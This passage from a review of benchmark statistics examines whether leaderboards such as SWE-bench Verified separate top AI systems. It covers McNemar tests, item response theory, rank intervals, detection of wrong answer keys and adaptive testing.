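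KR-20 falls from 0.994 for all 134 systems to 0.475 for the top ten, because the leaders are much closer in ability. Liu and colleagues cite rules of thumb of 0.90 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for research on groups. Lite doesn't separate neighbouring systems either, even though its KR-20 for the top ten is much higher, at 0.867.

### No neighbouring pair separates on Verified

Liu and colleagues ran an exact McNemar test on every pair of neighbours, using up to 30 systems from each set.

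| Set | Tasks | Range of scores tested | Neighbouring pairs | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 8.8 points | 29 | 0 |
| Lite | 299 | 21.1 points | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 18.3 points | 11 | 0 |
| Test | 2,294 | 52.4 points | 23 | 14 |

Models next to each other on the Verified leaderboard typically differ by one task in the total they solve, but there are 61 tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. With that much disagreement, one model would have to solve 17 more tasks than the other for the difference to be statistically significant. None of the 29 adjacent pairs came close to significance, and the smallest p-value was 0.545.

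The Test set separates systems better because it has more tasks and because its systems' scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%. Even if Verified had 2,294 tasks, with the same rate of disagreement, neighbouring systems would still need to be about 1.4 points apart to be distinguished, which is seven times the typical gap.

Comparing only neighbours is also a severe test, since neighbouring scores are bound to be close when 30 systems fall within 8.8 points. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differ significantly before correction for multiple tests and 41 after correction. Verified can separate many leading systems from those well below them, but it cannot put the top thirty in a strict order.

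Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reached a similar conclusion from the same submissions while giving each of Verified's 12 code repositories equal weight. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 39 could not be separated when tested one at a time, and none could be when tested together. Reweighting moved scores by up to 12 points and put a different system first. Equal weighting probably accounts for some of the unresolved pairs, because it makes the results noisier by giving a lot of weight to the few tasks from small repositories.

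In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found no significant difference between adjacent systems in the top ten of Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 or OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. They also rescored Verified with stricter tests from other researchers, which rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each system's accepted solutions. This reversed eight of the 18 adjacent pairs that had not been tied. Removing the same share of accepted solutions at random reversed about as many pairs, which is good evidence that the original order of adjacent systems was mostly noise.

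### Why deleting shared successes adds no power

The benchmark has 285 tasks that do not distinguish between any of the top ten systems. Liu and colleagues tried removing tasks like these by rescoring the top thirty systems on only the 209 tasks that separate some of the top twenty. The range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no neighbouring systems in the ranking that could be separated.

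Suppose one system leads another by 10 tasks and they disagree on 60. On 500 tasks, the lead is 2.0 points and its standard error is √60/500, or 1.5 points. Deleting 291 tasks on which they agree raises the lead to 4.8 points and the standard error to 3.7. The ratio of lead to standard error is still 1.3, because both are now divided by 209 instead of 500. Deletion saves computing time, but presenting the wider gaps as more precise measurement misleads readers.

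Removing the tasks that all of the top twenty systems solve can discard information, because some lower-ranked systems fail those tasks. Removing them narrowed the range of scores among the top thirty from 44 tasks to about 39.

Choosing items by their fitted discrimination can make a benchmark worse at separating the top systems. Liu and colleagues fitted the 2PL to all 134 systems. The tasks that no longer separate any of the top ten had an average discrimination of 2.52, compared with only 1.82 for those that still do. In an invented example, two strong systems have abilities of 1.4 and 1.7. An item with a = 2.52 and b = −0.6 gives them a 99.4% and a 99.7% chance of success. An item with a = 1.82 and b = 1.5 gives them 45% and 59%, so it separates them far better despite its lower discrimination.

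The fitted values describe how well an item separates systems across the whole pool, where the number of solved tasks ranges from 2 to 396. A designer who kept the items with the highest values would keep many that only separate old systems from new ones. Item information is a better guide because it accounts for difficulty. By that measure, Verified provides 2.3 times as much information about a typical system in the pool as about one in the top ten.

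### How many new tasks would be enough?

Suppose A passes b of the discordant items and B passes c. For A's lead to be significant, b − c must be at least 1.96√(b + c). If new tasks produce the same rate of disagreement and the same balance of wins, the benchmark has to grow by a factor of

k = 3.84 × (b + c)/(b − c)².

Liu and colleagues found that a significant difference between the closest untied neighbours near the top of Verified would typically take 52 times as many tasks, or about 26,000. A pair that splits 54 discordant tasks 28 to 26 gives this figure. If the split were 60% to 40%, significance would take 96 discordant tasks, or about 900 tasks in total. Tied systems split their discordant tasks evenly, so no number of similar tasks would separate them.

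Both totals are optimistic, because a benchmark that only just meets the condition has about an even chance of a significant result. For 80% power, they rise to about 53,000 and 1,800.

Liu and colleagues suggest accepting new tasks according to how much one-sided disagreement they add. Applying this rule to the systems being ranked would bias the result, just as it would to keep only the tasks that one model fails. A safer approach is to look for a new kind of task on which the systems differ, then draw fresh tasks of that kind without checking which systems solve them.

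Another option is to get more information from each task. Dong and colleagues found that numerical scores on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, divide its top ten models into three groups. When they recorded only whether each model beat the median human, the same runs left all ten in one group. Numerical scoring works only where quality has a natural scale, such as running time. They judged that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 have such a scale, but found none in a sample of 30 from Verified.

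### A score belongs to a model and its scaffold

Scores for the same model on SWE-bench vary widely with the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on SWE-bench Verified with nine scaffolds and solves between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, which is more than three times the range of the top thirty.

A fixed correction for each scaffold would not isolate the effect of the model, because a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent from the company EPAM solves 95 more tasks than SWE-agent, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it solves only 51 more. In two other comparisons, which scaffold does better depends on the model. These comparisons are observational, since each team chose its own combination and some worked harder on it than others. The records are also poor, with only 46% of Verified submissions naming a single model in a usable form.

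The submissions end in 2025, so the audit doesn't show how well Verified would separate the models of late 2026. Each entry is a single run, so Liu and colleagues could not measure how much a system's results would change if its team ran it again. In five cases in their data, a team resubmitted the same scaffold and model later, and the scores differed by 13 to 116 tasks. Changes to the scaffold probably explain some of that, but even the smallest difference is far larger than the typical gap between neighbouring entries.

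### Two benchmarks outside software

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) similarly analyzes IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulations. All twelve models tested answered 143 questions correctly, and all twelve got another five wrong, so 148 questions (36.5%) do not distinguish between any two of the models.

The other 258 items are not equally useful, although effective size counts them equally. If k of the twelve models pass an item, it separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 pairs. An item that one model fails separates 11 pairs, and an item that six models fail separates 36. The 134 items that between four and nine models pass make up a third of the benchmark but account for 68.9% of separations. The count ignores which models pass, so an item with a wrong answer key can get the highest value.

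The ranking also depends on how evaluators score the answers. Pall scored the same answers by text matching and with a small language model as judge. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero with only twelve models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last by text matching, but the judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers it reviewed that text matching had marked wrong. Changing the scoring rule also changes which items separate the models, so an effective size applies only to a particular scoring rule and group of models.

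*GeoRefer-Bench* separates most of its models. Models must mark objects in aerial photographs from descriptions such as "the greenhouses east of the pond", and an answer counts only if it includes exactly the right objects. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,881 queries about 130 scenes. They resampled whole scenes because queries about the same scene share objects. Of the 105 pairs of models, 98 differed significantly when tested one at a time, and 89 after Holm's correction.

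The benchmark separates 85% of its model pairs, mainly because the scores run from about 25% to 74%, which puts neighbouring models 3.5 points apart on average. Cao and colleagues put the benchmark's resolution at about 4 points for the table as a whole. The three leading models scored 74.1%, 73.2% and 70.1%, and no two of them differ significantly after correction, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model is best.

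### Tiers and rank intervals

If the results don't support a strict order, a leaderboard can group systems into tiers. Liu and colleagues start with the top system and work down the table. Each system joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than the tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one. This rule divides the top thirty on Verified into tiers of 8, 12 and 10 systems. With Holm's correction, it produces only two tiers, of 19 and 11 systems.

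Tiers are easy to read, but their boundaries are misleading. The eighth and ninth systems are in different tiers, although they solve 382 and 378 tasks and do not differ significantly. The first and eighth are in the same tier, although they are 14 tasks apart. This happens because two systems can differ significantly from each other even if neither differs significantly from a third system that scores between them. For example, if every pair disagreed on 60 tasks, a system that solved 386 would not differ significantly from one that solved 396 or one that solved 376, but those two would differ significantly from each other.

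The leader of a tier also tends to have been lucky, so comparing the other agents with it can separate agents that are equally good. Dong and colleagues simulated ten equally good agents. Applying Holm's correction only to the comparisons made while moving down the table split the agents into separate tiers in 11% to 24% of runs. A shuffling test that covers all pairs at once split them in 3% to 6% of runs.

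Rank intervals give each model its own range of plausible ranks, which avoids fixed edges. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build each interval from the number of models that are significantly better and the number that are significantly worse. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of significantly better models, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number of significantly worse ones. For each model, they apply Holm's correction at 2.5% in each direction, which gives the interval at least a 95% chance of containing the true rank.

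They applied this to 45 models in a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's o3 ranked second, with one model significantly better and 38 significantly worse, so its rank interval runs from 2 to 7. GPT-4.1 ranked twelfth, with an interval from 9 to 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in first place, was the only model whose interval contained a single rank.

Bootstrap intervals, found by resampling the data and recording each model's range of ranks, fail when models are tied. If four models are equally good, each could hold any of the four places, but the resampled ranks stay too close to the observed order. In simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the method based on significance tests. The 95% guarantee applies to each model separately, so it does not cover a model picked because it came first in the table.

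For a benchmark made up of many subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini predict where a model would rank on a new subject. They calculate a rank interval for each existing subject and combine these into a prediction interval. With 47 MMLU subjects, they sort a model's 47 lower limits and take the 12th, then sort the upper limits and take the 36th. This range has at least a 45% chance of containing the model's true rank on a new subject. That guarantee is weak, and a stronger one needs a wider range. More questions per subject make the ranks within each subject more certain, but they can't narrow the prediction interval much if the model is truly good at some subjects and poor at others.

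### Why "not separated" does not mean "equal"

A test that finds no significant difference between two models may have too few items to detect one. To show that the models are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

The top two systems on Verified have the same score, and each solves 18 tasks that the other fails. The standard error of their difference is √36/500, or 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 2.4 points. Someone who cares only about differences of 3 points or more can treat them as equal on tasks like these. Showing that they are within 1 point of each other would take about 2,800 tasks, even if their scores stayed equal. For a typical pair of neighbours on the leaderboard, whose scores differ by one task and whose results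 differ on 61, the interval runs from −2.9 to 3.3 points.

Systems that a benchmark cannot separate by pass rate may differ in ways it does not score, such as cost. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 form a single tier, but for the four whose costs Dong and colleagues could calculate from list prices, a typical run cost between $0.44 and $2.47, depending on the agent.

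## What item response models find in existing benchmarks

Researchers have fitted item response models to many well-known benchmarks besides SWE-bench to see which still separate the leading models, find errors in answer keys, and check whether a single ability can account for the scores.

### The first studies of language benchmarks

In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) collected people's answers to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They fitted item parameters to those answers, then estimated the ability of language software on the same scale. A system with high accuracy did not always get a high ability estimate, because the estimate also depended on which items it answered correctly. However, an item that separates people well may not separate software systems.

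Two 2021 papers fitted item response models to AI systems' own results. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues) studied the leaderboard for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and used the fitted values to find annotation errors and the questions that gave the most information about the systems. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues) compared 29 datasets using 18 models. HellaSwag and two reading tests, Quoref and MC-TACO, were best at separating the strongest models. SNLI and MNLI, two large sets of sentence pairs, were already saturated.

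### Eleven benchmarks on one scale

*Lost in Benchmarks?* repeats this analysis on 11 newer or still popular benchmarks, with 41,871 items in total. Its response matrix covers only 12 models. Eight were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. The other four were weak, such as Vicuna 7B, and the researchers added them because strong models alone would have passed most items.

Two neural networks estimate the values. One takes a label identifying an AI model and returns the model's ability. The other takes a label identifying an item and returns the item's discrimination, difficulty, floor and ceiling. Neither network receives the text of the questions. The 4PL formula turns the five numbers into a predicted chance of a pass, and training adjusts both networks together until the predictions fit the recorded results as closely as possible.

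The networks predicted passes and failures in results held back from training with 80% accuracy, compared with 71% to 72% for four standard ways of fitting the 4PL. The researchers also ranked the models separately on two parts of the held-back data. The networks' two rankings agreed perfectly, while those from the best standard methods had a Kendall correlation of 0.97, which means they ordered one of the 66 pairs of models differently.

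The table ranks seven of the 11 benchmarks by their items' average values, with 1 as the best. Headroom, which Vania and colleagues introduced, is the steepness of an item's curve at the strongest model's ability. An item with little headroom is saturated.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
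| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MMLU | 9 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| HellaSwag | 10 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| ARC Challenge | 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| MATH | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 2 | 11 | 11 |

The 11 benchmarks rank in nearly opposite order in the discrimination and information columns (Spearman correlation −0.82). GSM8K and MATH have highly discriminating items, but these mainly separate the weak models from the rest, as do the most discriminating tasks on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers kept only the most discriminating items, the strong models' scores hardly varied. HellaSwag, one of the best tests for separating strong models in 2021, now ranks tenth for difficulty.

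The difficulty of the hardest items in these benchmarks rarely exceeds 1, while DeepSeek-V3 has an ability above 3. If these estimates are taken literally, none of the benchmarks had items hard enough for the best models.

That reading is probably too strong. When strong models fail an item, the 4PL can account for it with either a high difficulty or a low ceiling, and a dozen models provide little evidence for choosing between them. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond are among the three hardest benchmarks and also have the two lowest average ceilings, so their low ceilings may partly reflect difficulty. The cause could be vague questions, as *Lost in Benchmarks?* suggests, or questions that are too hard for all 12 models.

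The evidence for contamination is also indirect, since it consists of items with unusually high floors. ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU have the highest floors on average, but an item's floor is high whenever weak models pass it, which they also do when the item is easy. The researchers did not check what any of the models had seen in training.

The values estimated for single items are unreliable. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 different patterns of passes and failures, so many of the 41,871 items must have identical columns in the matrix and cannot be distinguished by their results. When the researchers refitted the networks on random subsets of the items, the new values correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. Those refits used the same 12 models, so they do not show whether 12 other models would give similar values.

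### Finding wrong answer keys

Stronger models tend to match a wrong answer key less often than weaker ones do, as with item 5 of the invented response matrix. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to test for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Four ask which of several responses is best, and three are factual multiple-choice tests. The panel had 114 models, no two with nearly the same pattern of results.

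They first removed 1,822 items that could not help, mostly because every model gave the same answer. They then estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which success went along with success on the rest of the subset, so that wrong keys would have little influence on the scale. Finally, they held those abilities fixed and fitted each remaining item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. With a ceiling of 1, the chance of matching the key rises with ability. With a ceiling of 0, the formula becomes

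P = c × (1 − 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))),

which falls from c towards zero as ability rises. The method flags an item if the falling curve fits better.

Suppose 25 of 50 weak models match the answer key, but only 2 of 50 strong ones do. If the curve cannot fall as ability rises, the best fit is a flat line at 27%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.58 per model. A curve that can fall from 50% to 4% reaches about −0.43. The difference is 0.15, so the method flags the item. Items with larger differences rank higher on the list for review.

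The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer and about 166 were false alarms. Among the 200 items with the largest differences, excluding those without a clear answer, 95% had a wrong key. Of the items it didn't flag, 3% were faulty. If that rate holds for all 18,290 of them, the method found about 710 faulty items and missed about 550, so it caught somewhat more than half of the faulty items.

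GPT-5.4 produced these verdicts by weighing the judgments of several strong models. Land and Bikel reviewed the top of the list by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes judged the answer key correct when the question had no clear answer. A more basic problem is that the check is partly circular, because the method flags items on which strong models' answers differ from the key, and another strong model then judges which answer is right. If strong models share a misconception, both steps will make the same mistake.

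Some false alarms come from good questions with a tempting wrong option. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger models all choose that option. The results look just like those for a question with a wrong answer key.

A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models gave an answer different from the key, did almost as well. Its precision was 91.5% for the top 200 items and 78.6% for the top 874. The number of models mattered more than the formula. When the 4PL was fit to 57 models, 97% of its top 100 items had a wrong key. This fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven, where the simple count did better, at 75%. A 4PL fit to about a dozen models is therefore a poor basis for discarding individual items.

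The faults were concentrated in benchmarks that assign answers by a mechanical rule. RM-Bench's harder chat items, for example, pair a short correct response with a detailed one that contains planted errors. The method flagged 32% of those items, because the detail missing from the short response can matter more than the planted errors. It flagged less than 1% of items in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. One benchmark's preferred response about Japanese business etiquette tells readers to expect women to take the lead in meetings. Other errors had passed unchanged from an older benchmark into newer ones.

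GPQA Diamond had only six flagged items out of 165. Its makers kept a question only if two independent experts had answered it correctly. This is another reason to doubt that vague questions explain the low ceilings in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

Wrong keys also test for contamination more directly than high floors do. A model has little reason to agree with a wrong key unless it has seen the key or learned the rule that produced it. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores responses for use in training other models, agreed with 78% of the keys the method had flagged, while other models of its kind agreed with 38%. Its developers have not released its training data, so Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had seen the items or been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

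### Items that break the expected order

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, look for faulty items without fitting a logistic curve. Their method, BSDProbe, ranks six models by their accuracy on the benchmark and gives each model every item 20 times. On a good item, the pass rate should rise or stay level as the models get stronger.

Suppose the six models pass an item 4, 8, 17, 7, 18 and 19 times out of 20. The third model does much better than the fourth, so the closest sequence that never falls replaces 17 and 7 with their average, 12. BSDProbe measures how poorly this sequence fits the results, and flags the item if a fit that poor would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. An item with only a small reversal, such as 12 followed by 10, would not be flagged.

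The table gives the share of items flagged with three different sets of models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Mixed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

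The test has a false alarm rate of about 5%, so most of the flags on MATH could be due to chance. The figures for GPQA, MMLU and the two sets of factual questions are far too high to be due to chance, but a real reversal doesn't have to come from a bad item. The GSM8K questions were the same in all three columns, yet the share of flagged items rose from 3.8% to 28.1% when the models came from different developers. Models with different training are good at different things, and with 20 runs per item the test is sensitive enough to detect these differences.

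That probably explains much of the result for GPQA too. Small models do little better than guess on such hard questions, so their overall ranking predicts little about how they do on any one item. Land and Bikel flagged only 4% of GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. They tested whether the stronger models in a group of 114 were less likely to give the answer in the key, and in a group that large one model's peculiarities matter much less.

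Hu and colleagues describe one confirmed problem from each benchmark, including duplicate options, wrong reference answers and an error in their own processing of MATH. They do not report how many flagged items were faulty overall, so the method's precision is unknown. The choice of models also affects which items are flagged. When they used only three of the six models, including the weakest and the strongest, between 66% and 95% of items kept the same status, flagged or not flagged, depending on the benchmark and the models used.

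BSDProbe also shows that 62% of PopQA items failed to separate the Qwen3 models at all, even though the models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The best non-falling sequence for each of these items was flat.

### When discrimination changes a ranking

Rankings by estimated ability and by accuracy can differ when discrimination varies between items. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two rankings differ on seven benchmarks. Six came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with results for 2,211 models.

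Fitting the 2PL to so much data is slow, so they used majorization–minimization. Each step replaces the function that measures the fit's error with a simpler one, which equals the true error at the current estimates and is never below it elsewhere. Lowering the simpler function therefore lowers the true error too. On the leaderboard data, this method was 41 to 86 times as fast as the quickest alternative. A standard program for item response models failed to reach a solution on four of the six benchmarks.

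Qu and colleagues measured the variation in discrimination as its standard deviation divided by its mean. In the earlier example of models E and F, this ratio is 0.6. Benchmarks with higher ratios had lower Spearman correlations between ability and accuracy, both across all models and within the top 20%. Qu and colleagues also traced individual models on three benchmarks. The rankings by ability and by accuracy differed least on MATH, more on MMLU-Pro and most on GPQA. Even on MATH, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B rose substantially when ranked by ability.

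The direction of this result is expected, since the 2PL weights each pass by the item's discrimination. Noise could add to it, because discrimination estimates are unreliable when models score close to chance, and unreliable estimates vary more and disturb the ranking. Qu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may underrate the two Qwen models, but they had no outside ranking to test this against. Their method also prevents negative discrimination, so an item that stronger models tend to fail gets a weight near zero. This limits the damage from a wrong answer key but also hides the evidence that the key is wrong.

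The weights can also affect whole families of models. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, models with similar average scores on MMLU's government and politics questions fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and models derived from Mistral dominated one band. The choice between ranking models by average score and by estimated ability can therefore favour one family over another.

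### When one ability is not enough

In a multidimensional model, each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. A common form with two abilities is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − k))),

where k sets how hard the item is. Suppose model G has abilities of 1 and −1, and model H has −1 and 1. On an item with a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.3 and k = 0, G has a 77% chance of passing and H has 23%. On an item with the two discriminations exchanged, the chances are reversed. A test with equal numbers of both items would give the models the same score.

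*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, fitted a model of this kind to the results of 100 open-weight LLMs on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, but the fitting procedure had no information about which was which. It found the same two main abilities in repeated runs. One correlated with scores on the reasoning benchmarks and the other with scores on most of the safety benchmarks. The table shows each ability's correlation with scores on six of the benchmarks. The direction of a fitted ability is arbitrary, so the last column gives only the size of the correlation.

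| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Size of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | Safety | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

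BBQ separates models mainly by how well they reason. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model with no prejudice about age can still get it wrong by losing track of who did what. WMDP gives a better safety score to a model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking, so stronger models do worse on it. Averaging these two benchmarks with HarmBench would give a number that is hard to interpret. Questions within a single benchmark can also measure different things. HarmBench's questions about copyrighted text, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to the safety ability than its other questions.

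The two abilities predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model would pass a question it had not yet attempted, compared with 70% using only the model's average on the benchmark. But when Ai2 ranked models by their expected performance on a random set of new questions, the average did slightly better. Estimating several abilities is therefore more useful for explaining a score than for replacing it. The number of abilities also depends on the data analyzed, and a different selection of benchmarks could have produced different ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examines the same question within eight safety benchmarks.

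Luo and colleagues' map of BIG-Bench Hard also shows differences between models that have nothing to do with skill. In the benchmark's Web of Lies task, models have to work out whether a person is telling the truth. The right answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. This is the pattern they would produce if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No". Their overall scores, 49% and 51%, are too close to show this difference.

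To measure such habits, Luo and colleagues added to the formula a term for how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer is correct. They then ranked 1,348 models with and without the term's contribution. Of the 5,761 items, a small Phi-3 model passed 3,253 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passed 3,239, but their results differed on 2,158 items. With the term's contribution, Phi-3 ranked 396th and DeepSeek 344th. Without it, Phi-3 fell to 814th and DeepSeek rose to 97th. Most models moved much less, and the median change was 61 places.

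A further experiment gives reason for caution about taking the second ranking as the true one, even though the DeepSeek model's much larger size makes that ranking plausible. The researchers scored 17 models by which option letter they preferred, and again by which full answer text they preferred when no letters were shown. The two resulting rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, which fell to 0.88 after the researchers removed the estimated effect of the letters from the letter-based ranking. If the correction had isolated a bias towards certain letters, it should have brought the rankings closer together.

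Answering habits do not explain all of the structure in the results. In a separate analysis of 100 models, the map reduced the average squared error of predictions on held-out results from 0.112 to 0.105, even after the formula accounted for the task and the correct answer.

### What carries over to other languages

If an item's values describe the problem itself, they should still hold after translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tests this with about 100 models, all below 20 billion parameters, on MGSM in 11 languages and a translated version of MMLU in seven. The researchers ranked the items in each language by difficulty, discrimination and floor, and measured how well the rankings agreed across languages with Kendall's W. W is 1 if all languages give the same order, and would average about 0.09 for 11 unrelated orders.

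On MGSM, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, using 2PL estimates. Agreement on the floor, which only the 3PL includes, was 0.41. MMLU showed the same pattern. To check whether noisy estimates caused the disagreement over discrimination, the researchers fitted the values separately on two halves of the models. Within a language, the estimates from the two halves agreed strongly, so noise is probably not the main cause.

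Difficulty carries over between languages better than discrimination does, but only moderately well. Under the Rasch model, the correlation in difficulty between two languages averaged about 0.5, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, the researchers found that 48% of the MGSM items they tested and 32% of the MMLU items were significantly harder or easier in translation than in English. The average shift was more than one logit, enough to raise a model's chance of passing an item from 50% to about 75%. A designer who chooses items by their English parameter values would therefore have to check them again in every other language.

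### Hard mathematics that separated almost nobody

Item parameters also differ greatly between subjects within one benchmark. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* fits a separate 2PL to each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using archived results from about 6,500 models. For most models, the data are the probabilities they gave to the correct options. The table shows the two subjects with the highest average discrimination and the three with the lowest. The last column shows the share of the variation between items that a single underlying factor could explain.

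| Subject | Average discrimination | Items with zero discrimination | Median difficulty | Share from one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 1.93 | 5 of 193 | −0.9 | 63% |
| Miscellaneous | 1.88 | 97 of 783 | −0.9 | 61% |
| College mathematics | 0.24 | 58 of 100 | 1.2 | 28% |
| Abstract algebra | 0.17 | 46 of 100 | 2.1 | 26% |
| High school mathematics | 0.16 | 121 of 270 | 2.3 | 21% |

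The formula in this study multiplies discrimination by 1.7, so the curves are steeper than the same discrimination values would give without that factor. For an item with the average discrimination and median difficulty of high school mathematics, the expected result is 29% for an AI model one standard deviation below average ability and 41% for one that is one standard deviation above. For the corresponding item in government and politics, the expected results are 45% and almost 100%.

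The mathematics questions were hard for these models, but hard questions are useful only if some models can answer them for the right reason. Most of the models had to assign probabilities to the options without first working through the problem, so many of them were probably guessing. The low share for one factor also means that a single mathematical ability explains little of these results. The same questions might clearly separate models that write out their reasoning, or those models might answer nearly all of them correctly, but we can't tell which from the old results.

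## Do the fitted item values hold up? Smaller tests and simulations

If difficulty and discrimination are lasting properties of an item, values fitted on one group of models should also apply to other models. To check this, researchers split the models in a response matrix into two groups, fit the item values on one group, and use those values to choose a small set of items. They then see whether the other group's results on that small set reproduce its scores and ranking on the full benchmark. They need to compare this with a random subset of the same size, because almost any items will roughly rank a group of very unequal models. Researchers also run simulations, in which they set the true values themselves and see whether the fitting methods recover them.

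### Choosing a fixed subset

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) considers three ways to choose the items. Stratified random sampling is the simplest but can give large errors. Clustering groups items that earlier models tended to pass or fail together, and keeps one item from each group. This can work poorly for a model that specialises in one field, because passing one item may be a poor predictor of passing the others in its group. The third uses item response theory, for example by grouping items with similar fitted values.

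A subset chosen this way isn't a fair sample, so its plain average can be far from the full score. Evaluators can instead estimate a model's ability from the subset, use the fitted curves to calculate its chance of passing every other item, and average the results. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MetaEval*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, combine both kinds of estimate:

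estimated score = λ × average on the subset + (1 − λ) × predicted score,

λ = β²/(β² + σ²/k).

Here k is the number of items in the subset, σ² is the variance of a single result, and β is the estimated bias of the predictions. If β is 3 percentage points and σ² is 0.25, the subset's own average gets 26% of the weight with 100 items and 52% with 300.

### Choosing the next item during the test

A fixed subset gives weak and strong models the same items, although different items would be informative about each. Adaptive testing updates its estimate of a model's ability after every answer, then picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate.

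In an invented example, the test has four items and starts from a standard normal prior, so the first estimate is θ = 0. The table gives each item's information at each stage.

| Item | a | b | At the start (θ = 0) | After a pass on W (θ = 0.49) | After a failure on X (θ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.5 | 0 | **0.56** | – | – |
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | **0.78** | – |
| Y | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
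| Z | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 | **0.35** |

W is the most informative item at the start. The model passes it, and the estimate rises to 0.49. X, which is harder, is now the best choice. The model fails it, the estimate falls to 0.25, and Z comes next. A pass on Z would raise the estimate to 0.52. Y discriminates as sharply as X, but it isn't chosen in the first three rounds because it is too easy for this model.

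The prior counts as one unit of information, so the standard error is 1/√(1 + ΣI). It starts at 1 and is about 0.6 after three answers. Reducing it to 0.3 would take at least 11 items with a = 2, even if every item had a difficulty exactly equal to the model's ability. The evaluator can stop at a chosen standard error or after a fixed number of items.

### How much better than a random subset?

Early studies greatly reduced the number of items needed. Kang (2026) reports in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* that *tinyBenchmarks* reproduced full rankings from as few as 100 items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes how metabench, also from 2024, reduced six benchmarks with 28,632 items to less than 3% of that number. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* added adaptive selection in 2025 and made similar savings. But to judge how much of the saving comes from the fitted values,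 we need to know how well random items would have done.

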